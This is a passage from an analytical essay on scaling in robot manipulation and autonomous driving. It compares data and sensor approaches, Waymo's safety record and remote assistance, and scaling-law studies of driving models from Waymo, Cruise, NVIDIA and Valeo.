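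These problems with contact matter little to a car, which should touch nothing but the road. If it leaves a metre of space beside a parked van, an error of a few centimetres is harmless. A robot hand has to touch objects, and once it does, errors in position become errors in force. The hard part of simulating traffic is predicting what other people will do, and recordings of real traffic help with that. The argument from contact therefore applies to robots that handle objects, and it gives little reason to doubt that driving will scale.

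Developers are trying to learn from data the physics that they can't write down as equations. Many robot fingers are moved by tendons, cables that stretch and rub in ways that standard simulators handle badly. In work that Pei reviews, a neural network learned to predict the forces in these tendons to within 3% of the maximum motor force. This cut the sim-to-real gap by 41%, and a controller trained by reinforcement learning followed the intended fingertip paths 50% better on real fingers. But the network corrected only the simulation of the robot's own fingers, which stay much the same from day to day, while the objects they pick up change.

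A broader approach is to learn from video how a scene changes when a hand acts on it. *EgoStudy* (2026) describes several models trained this way on footage of people handling things. Because these models predict images, they may share the weakness that Goldberg sees in ordinary simulators, where a glass can look firmly held even though the forces are wrong.

In August 2026, Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* described a way to use simulation without relying on simulated physics. The company recorded a demonstration in a simulator and gave it to its model as an example. The real robot then did the task, although the model had never trained on simulated data. The demonstration only had to specify the task, because the model could draw on what it had learned from real objects to carry it out. Across ten short tasks, GEN-1.5 succeeded 59% of the time after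 a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, and 83% of the time after brief training on five minutes of data. Generalist gives no separate success rate for simulated demonstrations.

### Different bodies, fixed deadlines

Robot data depends on the body that produced it, whereas text works equally well for every language model, whoever typed it. Pei divides the mismatch between two hands, or between a human and a robot, into five parts: shape, the meaning of each command, what the cameras and sensors observe, physical properties such as friction and strength, and timing. *EgoStudy* notes that differences in how people and robots move can limit what transfers, even with accurate tracking of a person's hand. More human data isn't always better. In the DexWild study, which Pei cites, a robot trained on human and robot data in a five-to-one ratio did worse than one trained on a two-to-one ratio.

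Car makers mostly avoid this problem. Tesla's cars differ in size and in the generation of their cameras and computers, but they all have four wheels and take the same two commands, and the fleet that collects the data will also use it.

Transfer between robot bodies has improved faster than the sceptics expected. Zheng's team described human movements in terms of a 22-joint hand, then moved the model to a different robot with three-fingered hands. Success rates on both test tasks were more than 30 percentage points higher than without the human video. GEN-1 has no training on its robot body before its one hour of robot data, and Generalist has since extended it to a wide range of grippers and hands. All of these cases involve some data from the new body. Pei finds little evidence that a skill that depends on delicate contact can transfer to a very different hand without such data.

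A robot must also act on time. A chatbot can spend a minute on a difficult question, but a robot that lets a glass slip has far less time, since the glass falls about five centimetres in a tenth of a second. GEN-1.5 produces 100 actions per second. A larger model normally takes longer to run, so developers can't add parameters as freely as they can for a chatbot. One solution is for the model to predict a short sequence of movements at once, so that the robot can start on them while the model computes the next batch. Another is to put a small, fast controller underneath the large model to handle contact, which works but splits the system into stages again. Self-driving cars must also react quickly, since a car at 30 mph covers 1.3 metres in a tenth of a second.

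Moving faster also changes how friction behaves, blurs images, and leaves objects moving after the hand lets go. Teleoperated recordings are a poor source of fast movements because operators work slowly, with delayed images and little sense of touch. People wearing recording devices move at their normal speed. Generalist gives this as one reason GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, compared with about 34 for earlier models.

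### What an hour of recording is worth

Successive frames of a video are nearly identical, so an hour of it contains much less information than its size suggests. If each of n measurements has a correlation of ρ with the one before, and the correlation decays exponentially over time, then for estimating an average they are equivalent to about n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent measurements. An hour of video at 30 frames per second has 108,000 frames, which at a correlation of 0.99 would be equivalent to about 540 independent ones. Training a neural network is more complicated than estimating an average, but correlated frames still add less information than independent ones would. The 20,854 hours of video in *EgoScale* contain over two billion frames, but come from 9,869 scenes and 6,015 tasks.

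Robots at work can produce a lot of data with little variety. In *Science Robotics*, Goldberg put the largest robot dataset at one year, although his own company, Ambi, had collected 22 years of data. Ambi's robots had sorted over 100 million packages, but sorting is one task in one kind of place, and a general-purpose robot needs variety. *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?* argues that customers want success rates of roughly 97% to 99.9%, and that the easiest way to reach them is to make the job as uniform as possible. A robot that succeeds on nearly every attempt then rarely meets anything it could learn from. One of Xiaomi's robots took about four months to raise its success rate at inserting a nut from 90.2% to 98%.

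The same essay estimates how many situations a robot could face. It describes a two-armed robot with 18 numbers and each nearby object with six more. If each number can take ten values, one object gives 10^24 combinations and ten objects give 10^78, close to the number of atoms in the known universe. But a count this large doesn't show that scaling will fail, because language has a similar number of combinations. Seventeen tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form about 10^80 sequences, and models write good sentences after seeing a tiny fraction of them. Success depends on how much a model can learn from one situation about the next, which the count doesn't measure.

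Driving is the essay's main exception because it is a single task valuable enough to repeat endlessly and varied enough to keep producing new situations. But most hours of driving are uneventful, so Tesla filters its footage heavily.

For hand skills, the quality of training data can matter more than the quantity. Pei describes a test in which the developers of a model called Liber-0 gave different versions of it the same final training. The version that had first learned from 10,000 hours of glove recordings did better than the one that had learned from 2 million hours of web video. If results like this hold up, Generalist's 57 years of data may be worth more than YouTube's 35,000, and the best way to close Goldberg's data gap may be to record people's hands more accurately.

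## The case for combining learning with engineering, maps and more sensors

Goldberg, whose 100,000-year estimate is a well-known argument against waiting for scale, agrees with Sutton about the long run. He expects models that learn everything from data to overtake hand-built methods eventually, and general-purpose robots to become common. But he questions how soon this will happen, and investors and the public may not wait that long. He therefore wants developers to combine learned models with "good old-fashioned engineering" to put robots into paid work now, and to let those robots collect the missing data.

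### Good old-fashioned engineering

Goldberg is referring to engineering methods based on geometry and physics that were developed long before modern AI. Engineers split a job into modules, as in a traditional self-driving system, so that they can repair or replace one without touching the others. For example, in a robot that picks parcels out of a bin, inverse kinematics calculates the joint angles that will put the gripper at a chosen point. Motion planning finds a path to that point that doesn't hit the side of the bin. A feedback controller compares the joints' actual positions with the planned ones many times a second and corrects the difference. None of this needs training data, because the builders know the arm's dimensions. Learning is useful for deciding where to grip something like a crumpled plastic bag, because nobody can write down rules for that.

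Goldberg's list also includes the Kalman filter, a method of state estimation, which means working out something the machine can't measure exactly, such as its own position. The filter predicts the position from the previous estimate, takes a new measurement, and averages the two, giving more weight to the more precise one. For two independent estimates x₁ and x₂ with typical errors σ₁ and σ₂, the average is:

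x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Suppose a robot's wheel sensors indicate that it has rolled 10.0 metres, give or take 0.3, and its camera indicates 10.6 metres, give or take 0.1. Weighting each reading by the inverse square of its error gives a combined estimate of 10.54 metres, with a slightly smaller error than the camera's alone. A neural network could learn this rule from enough examples, but an engineer can program it without any, and it is provably the best possible weighting if the errors are independent and their sizes are right.

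Ambi's robots combine learning with engineering. They have sorted 100 million packages in 22 robot-years, or about 520 an hour. A few times an hour, a robot drops a package and a person helps out. If "a few" means three, the success rate is about 99.4%, which is high enough for customers to pay for the machines. Recordings from this paid work improve the robots' performance, and Ambi has used what it learned from sorting to build a second machine that stacks packages, a very different skill.

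Goldberg co-founded Ambi, and he offers no comparison with a purely learned robot doing the same job. So Ambi's success shows that the combination works, but not that the engineering was necessary. Generalist's GEN-1, which learned mostly from recordings of people, has since come close to Ambi's success rate, though on other simple jobs. The flywheel has also so far extended only from one warehouse task to another.

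His other example is Waymo, although he says only that he has "been told" it combines the two approaches. Waymo has by far the larger public record and also differs from Tesla in its sensors and maps.

### Inferring distance and measuring it

Waymo's sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars. A Tesla drives with cameras alone and has to infer how far away things are.

The simplest way to do that uses two cameras side by side. A nearby object appears at noticeably different positions in the two images, and a distant one at almost the same position. If the cameras are B metres apart and have a focal length of f pixels, an object whose position differs by d pixels is at a distance z = f·B/d. An error of δd in measuring that difference causes a distance error of:

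δz = z²·δd/(f·B)

With f = 1,000 pixels, B = 0.3 metres and δd = 0.25 pixels, the error is about 2 metres at 50 metres and 8 metres at 100 metres. At 100 metres the two images differ by only three pixels, so a quarter-pixel error is one twelfth of the difference.

Tesla's network doesn't follow this formula exactly. It learns to judge distance from several cameras, and it can use the usual size of a car, the point where tyres meet the road, and the way the picture changes as the Tesla moves. With these clues, it can do better than the formula in ordinary traffic. But some of them depend on having similar objects in the training data, and size is a less useful clue for a mattress in the road, which has no standard size.

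An error of 2 metres at a distance of 50 metres rarely matters in itself, but it becomes a problem when the car needs to know how fast the gap is closing. Two distance readings taken half a second apart, each with an independent error of 2 metres, give a closing speed with an error of nearly 6 metres per second, or 13 mph. Averaging over more frames reduces the error but takes time.

Lidar measures distance by timing a laser pulse to an object and back. The round trip takes 667 nanoseconds for an object 100 metres away, and a timing error of 0.2 nanoseconds shifts the result by 3 centimetres at any distance. Distant objects are still harder to detect because fewer pulses hit them and dark surfaces reflect little light. Radar does the same with radio waves, which pass through fog, and it measures speed directly from the change in the echo's frequency. It is poor at measuring direction. A beam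 two degrees wide covers 3.5 metres at a distance of 100 metres, about the width of a lane, so radar can fail to distinguish a stopped car from a sign beside the road. Neither sensor can detect whether a traffic light is red, so every self-driving car has cameras, and the dispute is only about whether to add other sensors.

### Tesla's reply

In August 2025 Musk wrote on X that lidar and radar make a car less safe, because the software has to decide which sensor to rely on when they disagree. He said Tesla had turned off its radars for this reason. The weighted average above handles the easy version of this problem. If a camera puts a car at 52 metres, give or take 2, and a lidar puts it at 50 metres, give or take 0.1, the combined answer is 50.005 metres. This is almost exactly the lidar's reading, because the lidar is much more precise, and the software needs no further rule to choose between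 them.

Sensor readings are hard to reconcile when a radar echo from a metal bridge looks like a stopped car but the cameras show an empty lane. Averaging the two makes no sense. Software that acts on the radar will sometimes brake hard for nothing on a motorway, but if it ignores the radar, there is little benefit in having one. Musk's argument is therefore fairly strong against a coarse radar. It is weaker against lidar, which returns enough points to outline an object, so the software can check the outline against the camera image. A network can also learn from the raw readings of all the sensors together, instead of choosing between separate conclusions drawn from each.

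His other objection, cost, was stronger when a single roof-mounted lidar cost about $75,000. The Chinese manufacturer Hesai priced its 2025 model for ordinary cars at under $200, although Waymo's sensors are surely more expensive. The bigger obstacle for Tesla may now be that the millions of cars it has sold have no lidar, so the recordings they collect contain no lidar data.

Other carmakers are split on lidar. Xpeng removed it from its updated G6 and G9 in 2025. Volvo dropped it from the 2026 versions of its EX90 and ES90, but blamed its supplier rather than the technology. Rivian announced in December 2025 that it would add lidar to its R2. Nissan's prototype with Wayve's software has 11 cameras, five radars and a lidar, so a company can choose end-to-end learning and still keep the extra sensors.

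### Maps

Before Waymo opens a new area, its staff drive the streets in lidar-equipped cars and build a three-dimensional map of lanes, kerbs, signs and traffic lights. A driverless car compares its live sensor readings with this map to find its position to within centimetres. Satellite positioning can be several metres off among tall buildings, enough to put the car in the wrong lane. The car also uses the map to work out where to look for a traffic light hidden behind a lorry.

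Mapping has evidently not prevented Waymo from expanding quickly, despite the usual criticism that it slows expansion. Waymo served five US cities at the start of 2026 and 15 by November (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). In October alone, it added nearly 250 square miles in five existing markets (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Mapping may still make that growth expensive, but its more serious weakness is that a map goes out of date whenever a road crew moves the lanes.

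### Waymo's crash record

Waymo reports 271.3 million miles with no human driver through June 2026, or about 1,030 years of nonstop driving at 30 mph. That is well above the 200-odd million miles Kothari gave. The fleet had 4,488 cars in November. People familiar with Waymo's plans told Semafor that the company aims for 20,000 by the end of 2027 (cited in Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

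Waymo compares its crashes with those human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts below follow from its published differences and percentages. The ranges cover random (Poisson) variation in Waymo's crash count but not any error in the human figure.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
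| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

These reductions are too large to be due to chance, so the main uncertainty is whether the human benchmark is fair. Waymo bases the benchmark on police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excludes freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

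The weighting by neighbourhood matters more. Waymo's cars have similar rates of injury crashes in San Francisco and Phoenix, at 0.67 and 0.56 per million miles, but the estimated rates for human drivers are 6.71 and 1.95. The calculated reduction is therefore 90% in San Francisco and 71% in Phoenix, and nearly all of that difference comes from the estimates for human drivers.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, made its own comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers read the crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and trivial incidents, and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. Treating the 64 as a random count gives a range of roughly 59%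 to 75% for the reduction. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human one. For injury crashes alone, IIHS found a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure, so Waymo's advantage looks smaller when minor collisions are also counted.

A further objection is that the average human drives an older car without automatic emergency braking. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, tested this objection using insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars. Both groups of drivers include people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo has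 not published a crash-rate comparison with sober and attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles such people drive.

Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had 404. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, while human drivers would have had 169. The reduction may be larger at intersections because a car that never runs a red light and watches every direction at once can avoid most collisions there, but can do less about a driver who hits it from behind.

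Waymo's record also gives a rough test of the data flywheel. An early study, which *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises, found 80% fewer injury crashes over the first 7.1 million driverless miles. After 38 times as many miles, the reduction is 82%. Waymo has moved into new cities and the method has changed, so the cars may have improved more than these figures suggest. Still, the flywheel seems to have let Waymo drive in more places at about the same level of safety, rather than making each mile much safer.

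### Closed lanes and school buses

None of these comparisons covers Waymo's worst problem of 2026, because its crash data leave out freeways and the cars involved didn't hit anything. In May, videos showed Waymo cars driving through freeway construction zones. Waymo stopped freeway rides, recalled the cars and updated their software. At the end of July, Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* that the rides were about to return. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. One car briefly used the shoulder to try to overtake police officers who were slowing the traffic. California banned Waymo from its freeways on 11 November, and the company then withdrew from freeways everywhere. It was still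 working on a permanent fix at the end of the month.

Waymo has had a similar problem with school buses. It updated its software in late 2025 to stop its cars from passing buses with flashing red lights. Federal investigators are now examining that update because most of the known violations came after it, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). They are also investigating a January crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. Another update has gone better so far. Waymo changed how its cars respond to hand signals after one car stopped at a police officer's signal, moved again when something briefly blocked the officer from view, and had a collision. Waymo finished that update before it filed the recall.

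These cases weaken Goldberg's claim that engineers can find the faulty module and fix it. Engineers tried that with construction zones, and the problem came back. More sensors would probably not have helped much, since a lidar can locate a traffic cone to within centimetres without showing that a row of cones means the lane is closed. Recognising a closed lane is closer to the kind of judgement Elluswamy wants a network to learn from examples.

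The engineering approach does have a good way to limit the damage from failures, by restricting where the cars drive. Waymo could take its Level 4 system off freeways while its cars kept carrying passengers on city streets. Its first response to a recall over flooded roads, earlier in 2026, was also to restrict where the cars could go.

### The people who help the cars

When a Waymo car encounters a confusing situation, it can request advice from a remote assistance agent, who doesn't steer the car. Waymo (2026) said in February that about 70 agents were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. About half of the agents work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Only a US-based team that handles crashes and other incidents may move a stopped car. All agents must have a driving licence.

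The companies say their cars will ignore dangerous advice from remote agents. Senator Markey's office (2026), which questioned seven operators, doubts this after a federal investigation into an incident with a Waymo car. If the senator is right, the remote agents are part of the safety system, and the car can act on their mistakes.

In his forecast for the decade to 2036, Brooks thinks the key measure for driverless taxis is how often humans have to intervene, because that determines profit and so whether the business survives. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, also describes the other human work involved. Waymo pays gig workers around $20 for small jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open, and others tow, clean and charge the cars. A taxi driver does much of this as part of the job. Brooks also argues that a car that needs remote advice falls short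 of what was promised for Level 4, though SAE's definitions allow such advice as long as the system does the driving.

Waymo doesn't publish how often its cars request help. Brooks reports a belief that they do so every few miles, and Waymo's other figures allow a rough check. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week, and the fleet drove about four million miles a week. If the cars requested help every three miles, each agent would get 113 requests an hour, or one every 32 seconds. Agents could answer simple yes-or-no questions at that pace, but they would have no time to spare, so the true rate is probably lower.

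Waymo had too few spare agents on 20 December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from an agent first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and requests came in faster than the agents could answer them. Cars waiting for an answer blocked intersections, and Waymo suspended its service. If each of 3,000 cars normally needs an agent 1% of the time, 30 agents are busy on average and 70 are plenty. If a blackout raises the share to 5%, the fleet needs 150. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they would need to request confirmation less often.

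Brooks has been too pessimistic about Waymo before. In 2018 he predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major US city would pick up and drop off passengers wherever they liked before 2032. By his own account, Waymo seemed to have such a service by 2024, with humans helping in the background. Waymo's labour numbers so far are also better than his tone suggests. At the February ratio, 20,000 cars would need about 470 agents on duty, while ordinary taxis would need 20,000 drivers. The cost of everyone else who looks after the cars is harder to estimate, and it could be high enough that he turns out to be right.

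### Lidar, maps or learning?

Waymo is the best evidence that a car can drive safely in a city without a human at the wheel, but its approach differs from Tesla's in too many ways for its success to settle the dispute about sensors. Besides lidar and radar, its cars use detailed maps and remote agents. The company also owns and maintains the cars, chooses where they go, and tests them in each new area in stages before opening service to the public.

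Waymo also relies on learning far more than the phrase "good old-fashioned engineering" suggests. In December 2025 it described a large foundation model, which it adapts to several jobs. The model takes in camera, lidar and radar data and draws partly on Google's Gemini. Waymo trains big versions in its data centres and uses them to teach smaller ones that fit in the car. A separate layer of software then checks each path the model proposes, so engineers now limit what the learned driver may do instead of telling the car how to drive.

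A cleaner test would change one thing at a time. Waymo's sixth-generation system has fewer than half as many cameras as the fifth and one fewer lidar, so separate crash rates for the two would show whether the cars could be as safe with fewer sensors. But Waymo pools the data from all its hardware and software versions, because splitting it would leave too few crashes to compare. The other possible test is for a camera-only fleet to drive hundreds of millions of miles without a supervisor on board and publish its mileage and crashes, as Waymo does. If its injury rate matched Waymo's on similar streets, lidar would look like a way to reach that level of safety sooner. Goldberg could easily accept that result, because his case for engineering was always about the next few years.

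## Do driving models improve predictably with scale?

Waymo pools the crash data from all its software versions, so its road record can't show whether larger models or more data make a better driver. Waymo researchers Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) studied that question in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*. They trained 84 models of different sizes on different amounts of data and measured how well the models predicted traffic in recordings. They then let models of increasing size drive a simulated car.

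### Traffic as a sequence of tokens

The models use the output of Waymo's perception software as input, rather than camera images. This input includes each nearby road user's size, its position and speed over the past five seconds, the locations of road lines, and the states of traffic lights. From this, a model predicts the next 11 seconds of movement for eight road users at once, one of which can be the Waymo car itself.

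To make this resemble language modelling, the researchers turn movement into tokens from a fixed list. Each token stands for a small change to a road user's current motion. If a cyclist rode 3 metres in the last half second, one token means another 3 metres straight ahead, and others mean slightly more, slightly less or a drift to one side. A training example contains 176 tokens, one every half second for each of the eight road users. The model is trained with the same loss as a language model. Each prediction becomes part of the input for the next step, so if the model predicts that a car will brake, it can then predict that the cyclist behind will slow down.

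The data came from about 500,000 hours of manual driving by Waymo's safety drivers, in 59.8 million 30-second segments. The researchers cut each segment into 16-second windows that start 1.5 seconds apart, which gave them 541 million training examples. Neighbouring examples therefore overlap by about 90%.

### Finding the best size for each budget

Waymo set seven compute budgets and trained models of different sizes at each, from 0.9 million to 118 million parameters overall. At each budget, loss plotted against model size forms a U, because the smallest models can't represent enough patterns and the largest, which get the fewest examples, haven't seen enough traffic. The bottom of the U marks the best size for that budget. Power laws fitted through the seven best sizes and the matching numbers of examples gave:

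best model size ∝ C^0.63

best number of examples ∝ C^0.44

Ten times the compute therefore requires about 4.3 times the parameters and 2.8 times the examples, compared with 3.2 times each for language models. The difference may be smaller, because the exponents for parameters and examples have uncertainties of 0.08 and 0.06 and could be as close as 0.55 and 0.50, which is nearly an even split.

At the same training compute, the best driving model has about a fiftieth as many parameters as the best language model. With 10^20 operations, the rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives a language model of about 900 million parameters, so the driving model would have about 18 million. Because the driving model is smaller, the same compute trains it on more examples.

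Baniodeh and colleagues suggest two reasons, neither of which they tested. Most driving is uneventful, so a model must train on a lot of it to see enough unusual situations. Also, a language model has to store many facts, while driving depends more on spatial reasoning, which may take fewer parameters. The form of the input probably helps too, since perception software has already simplified the raw sensor data.

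### What fits in the car

A small best size helps because a car has to run the model on its own computer. In Waymo's driving simulations, the model generates 128 possible paths ten times a second. At roughly two operations per parameter per token, the largest model in the study would need about 4.5 trillion operations a second to do this. A model 50 times larger would need over 200 trillion, and the car's computer also has to process camera, lidar and radar data.

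Cruise, another robotaxi developer, also faced this limit. In *DriveGPT*, Huang, Wolff and colleagues (2024) trained models with up to 1.4 billion parameters on the same kind of input, but the model that drove their car had 8 million. It responded in under 50 milliseconds on a single onboard graphics processor.

Developers can improve a small model's predictions by having it generate more paths. Waymo's researchers had three models of different sizes generate between 8 and 1,024 paths for each scene, then grouped these into six representative ones. With more paths, the best of the six came closer to the path the road user took, and a small model could match a larger one that generated fewer. But the gains shrank, and past a certain point the larger model needed less compute to reach the same accuracy. The researchers suggest that a car could use more compute on difficult scenes and less on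 empty roads.

Waymo also eases the limit on model size by using large models to train smaller ones, because only the smaller models have to run on the car's computer.

### The bend in the curve

Waymo's lowest loss kept falling as compute grew, but more slowly than a power law predicts. A power law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and Waymo's points bend away from the line. The researchers got a much better fit by adding a constant:

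L(C) = a·C^b + L∞

Here b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows, and L∞ corresponds to the irreducible loss in the formula for language models. If L∞ is irreducible, Waymo's models were approaching the point where the only error left comes from people being unpredictable.

Baniodeh and colleagues doubt that this is the main reason. They suspect that the dataset was too small, that the overlapping windows contain less new information than the same number of separate windows would, and that the scene description leaves out too much. For example, it records a car's position, heading, speed and size but not its indicators, so a model might fail to predict a turn that a human driver would expect. If they are right, richer inputs and more varied data would lower the constant.

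Even a true floor would only limit how well a model can predict what people will do, and a car can drive safely without perfect predictions. The study's narrow range of compute is a bigger reason for caution. Its training budgets ran from about 10^18 operations to at most a few hundred times that, while training Chinchilla took about 6 × 10^23. Kaplan and colleagues' fits for language covered seven orders of magnitude, compared with about two for Waymo's.

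### From prediction to simulated driving

For the closed-loop test, the researchers briefly retrained their models to plan only for the Waymo car and to follow a given route. Each model then drove in 30-second simulations. Some of the other road users repeated recorded movements, and others were learned models that could react. Every tenth of a second, the software generated 128 possible paths and picked one for the car to follow, favoring paths that were closer on average to the others and went further along the route.

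A scenario counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. The researchers adjusted the bonus so that all the models were about equally assertive, because a less assertive model might have avoided collisions just by waiting. As training compute grew, the number of failures fell along a curve shaped like the loss curve.

This result was notable because several earlier studies had found that better open-loop scores did not lead to better driving. Baniodeh and colleagues point out that those studies compared models with different designs and training objectives, while theirs varied only scale. They also say their range of compute is too small to establish a scaling law for closed-loop driving.

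One weakness is that hesitating too long at a junction counts as a failure, just as hitting a cyclist does. Part of the improvement may therefore come from matching the pace of human drivers, and the combined count doesn't show how much collisions fell.

### When data runs out before compute

Huang and colleagues at Cruise had 120 million examples of human driving, and data limited them more than compute did. With 21 million examples or fewer, model size made almost no difference to the loss. With all 120 million, larger models did better up to 94 million parameters, after which the loss levelled off and then rose. The billion-parameter model was therefore too big for its dataset. They estimated that cutting the best loss by 10% would take 350 million more examples, and cutting it by 20% would take 1.4 billion more.

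Measures closer to driving improved more than the loss did. When a 26-million-parameter model trained on 120 million examples instead of 2.2 million, its planned paths overlapped with other road users and left the road each 80% less often. Larger models also kept planning slightly fewer collisions after the loss had levelled off, with 8% fewer at 163 million parameters than at 94 million. But these results are open-loop, so no other driver could react to the planned path.

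An easy way to get more training examples is to record everyone else on the road. Waymo's researchers trained models only on the movements of other road users, then tested how well the models predicted the movements of Waymo's own car. Ten miles of observing others helped as much as two or three miles of Waymo's own driving. All the observations came from Waymo's sensors on streets where Waymo drives, so footage from elsewhere could be less useful.

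Which examples a company adds also matters. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that, in earlier work on the ONE-Drive driving dataset, adding rare scenarios helped more than adding random ones. This supports Tesla's practice of filtering its footage.

### Learning from camera images

Waymo and Cruise both gave their models the output of a perception system. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) instead trained an end-to-end model on images from a front camera, along with the car's speed and an instruction such as "turn". They repeatedly doubled the training data, from 16 hours to 8,192, and measured the distance between the model's planned position after three seconds and the human driver's actual position.

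They also tested whether a scaling law could forecast the benefit of more data. They fitted curves to the results from datasets of up to 2,048 hours, then used the curves to predict how many hours of data the model would need to reach the error it actually reached at 8,192 hours.

| Manoeuvre | Share of data | Error at 8,192 hours | Hours forecast for that error | Hours a larger network needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
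| Lane keeping | 91.8% | 0.88 m | 4,931 | 2,970 |
| Lane changes | 3.0% | 1.54 m | 10,000 | 1,815 |
| Turns | 5.2% | 1.73 m | 2,789 | 2,597 |
| All driving | 100% | 0.91 m | 4,793 | about 3,000 |

The forecast for turns was too optimistic by a factor of almost three. Turns and lane changes had about twice the error of lane keeping and made up only 8% of the data. A company that collects driving data at random therefore gets mostly more lane keeping, which its model already does best. Adding two side cameras made no difference to lane keeping but cut the error in turns and lane changes by 4 to 5%.

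When the team refitted the curve to all the data, it leveled off only about 7% below the error at 8,192 hours, so further gains appeared to require far more data. A 1% improvement would take about 4,000 more hours, 3% would take 29,000, and 5% would take 273,000, or 31 years of nonstop driving.

The floor depended on the size of the network. With about 3,000 hours of data, a network with 31.5 million parameters matched the best error of the one with 18.4 million. Someone who had scaled only the data would have concluded that driving performance was close to its limit. Waymo's constant can't have quite the same explanation, because its curve already uses the best model size at each budget, but it could shift similarly if the inputs improved.

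Naumann and colleagues had much worse results in closed loop. They tested their models in two simulated motorway scenarios with little traffic, where the main task was to stay in the lane, and measured how far the car drove before it left the road. More data helped up to 256 hours. After that, the distance stayed at about one kilometre, although the open-loop error was still falling. A larger planning network didn't help, and neither did altering the training images to look more like the simulator's.

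They blame this partly on small errors building up in imitation learning. Waymo's models also learned by imitation, but they had several advantages. They received a description of the scene that is much the same in a simulator as on a real street, while the simulator gave NVIDIA's model artificial images. Their input also covered the previous five seconds, and they chose among 128 paths, while NVIDIA's model planned a single path from the current images. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters most.

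### Predicting images as well as actions

A large network learns very little from each image when it is trained to predict only a few steering points. In *DriveVLA-W0*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2025) tried to fix this by also training their models to predict the images themselves, which contain far more detail. They started from two vision-language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, one that represents images as tokens and one that uses continuous values. They trained each on up to 70 million front-camera frames. The table gives the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path over three seconds.

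| Model | 70,000 frames | 700,000 frames | 70 million frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image tokens, actions only | 2.85 m | 1.54 m | 1.48 m |
| Image tokens, with image prediction | 2.75 m | 1.60 m | 1.06 m |
| Continuous values, actions only | 3.15 m | 1.42 m | 1.11 m |
| Continuous values, with image prediction | 2.53 m | 1.34 m | 1.06 m |

Of the two models trained only on actions, the first gained almost nothing from the last hundredfold increase in data. The second model's error fell by 22% over the same range and ended up close to that of the versions with image prediction. Li and colleagues' conclusion that action-only models soon stop improving therefore holds for only the first. The results show that the training target can matter a lot, but three dataset sizes and 100 test scenarios are too few to fit a reliable scaling law.

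Increasing model size alone did little to improve performance. The team also trained an older design at 50 million and 7 billion parameters. On the full dataset, the larger version reduced the path error by only 3% and had a higher collision rate.

Large models were also slow. The basic version of DriveVLA-W0 took 118 milliseconds to produce a plan. Using a smaller network of 500 million parameters for the final planning step cut this to 74 milliseconds. Both times are from an H200, a data-centre chip, so a car's computer would probably be slower.

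The best test so far of a forecast in this field comes from video prediction. Besnier, Cao and colleagues at the French company Valeo trained over 200 models, with up to 1.1 billion parameters, to generate driving video from a starting frame (*How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?*, 2026). The loss followed power laws with a floor, and the part above the floor fell with compute at an exponent of 0.154, almost the same as for language. Before training a model with 9 billion parameters, the team predicted that its loss would be 0.0753. The actual loss was 0.0781, so the prediction was off by 3.6%.

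That is less impressive than it sounds, because the 1.1-billion-parameter model had already reached 0.0828. The larger model achieved just under two-thirds of the predicted gain over that figure. Besnier and colleagues attribute the shortfall to a change in training settings that they needed to keep the larger model stable.

They also found that the amount of unique footage mattered little. For a model with 135 million parameters, replacing the 5,500 hours with 55 hours shown many times over raised the loss by only 4%. Cruise's finding that data was the bottleneck came from a different task, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with this result. Any 55 hours of footage probably contains most of what a model must learn to generate the next two seconds of video, such as how a road surface looks as the car moves over it. But it may not include an example of how to get past two double-parked vehicles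 with traffic coming the other way.

### Letting the model practise

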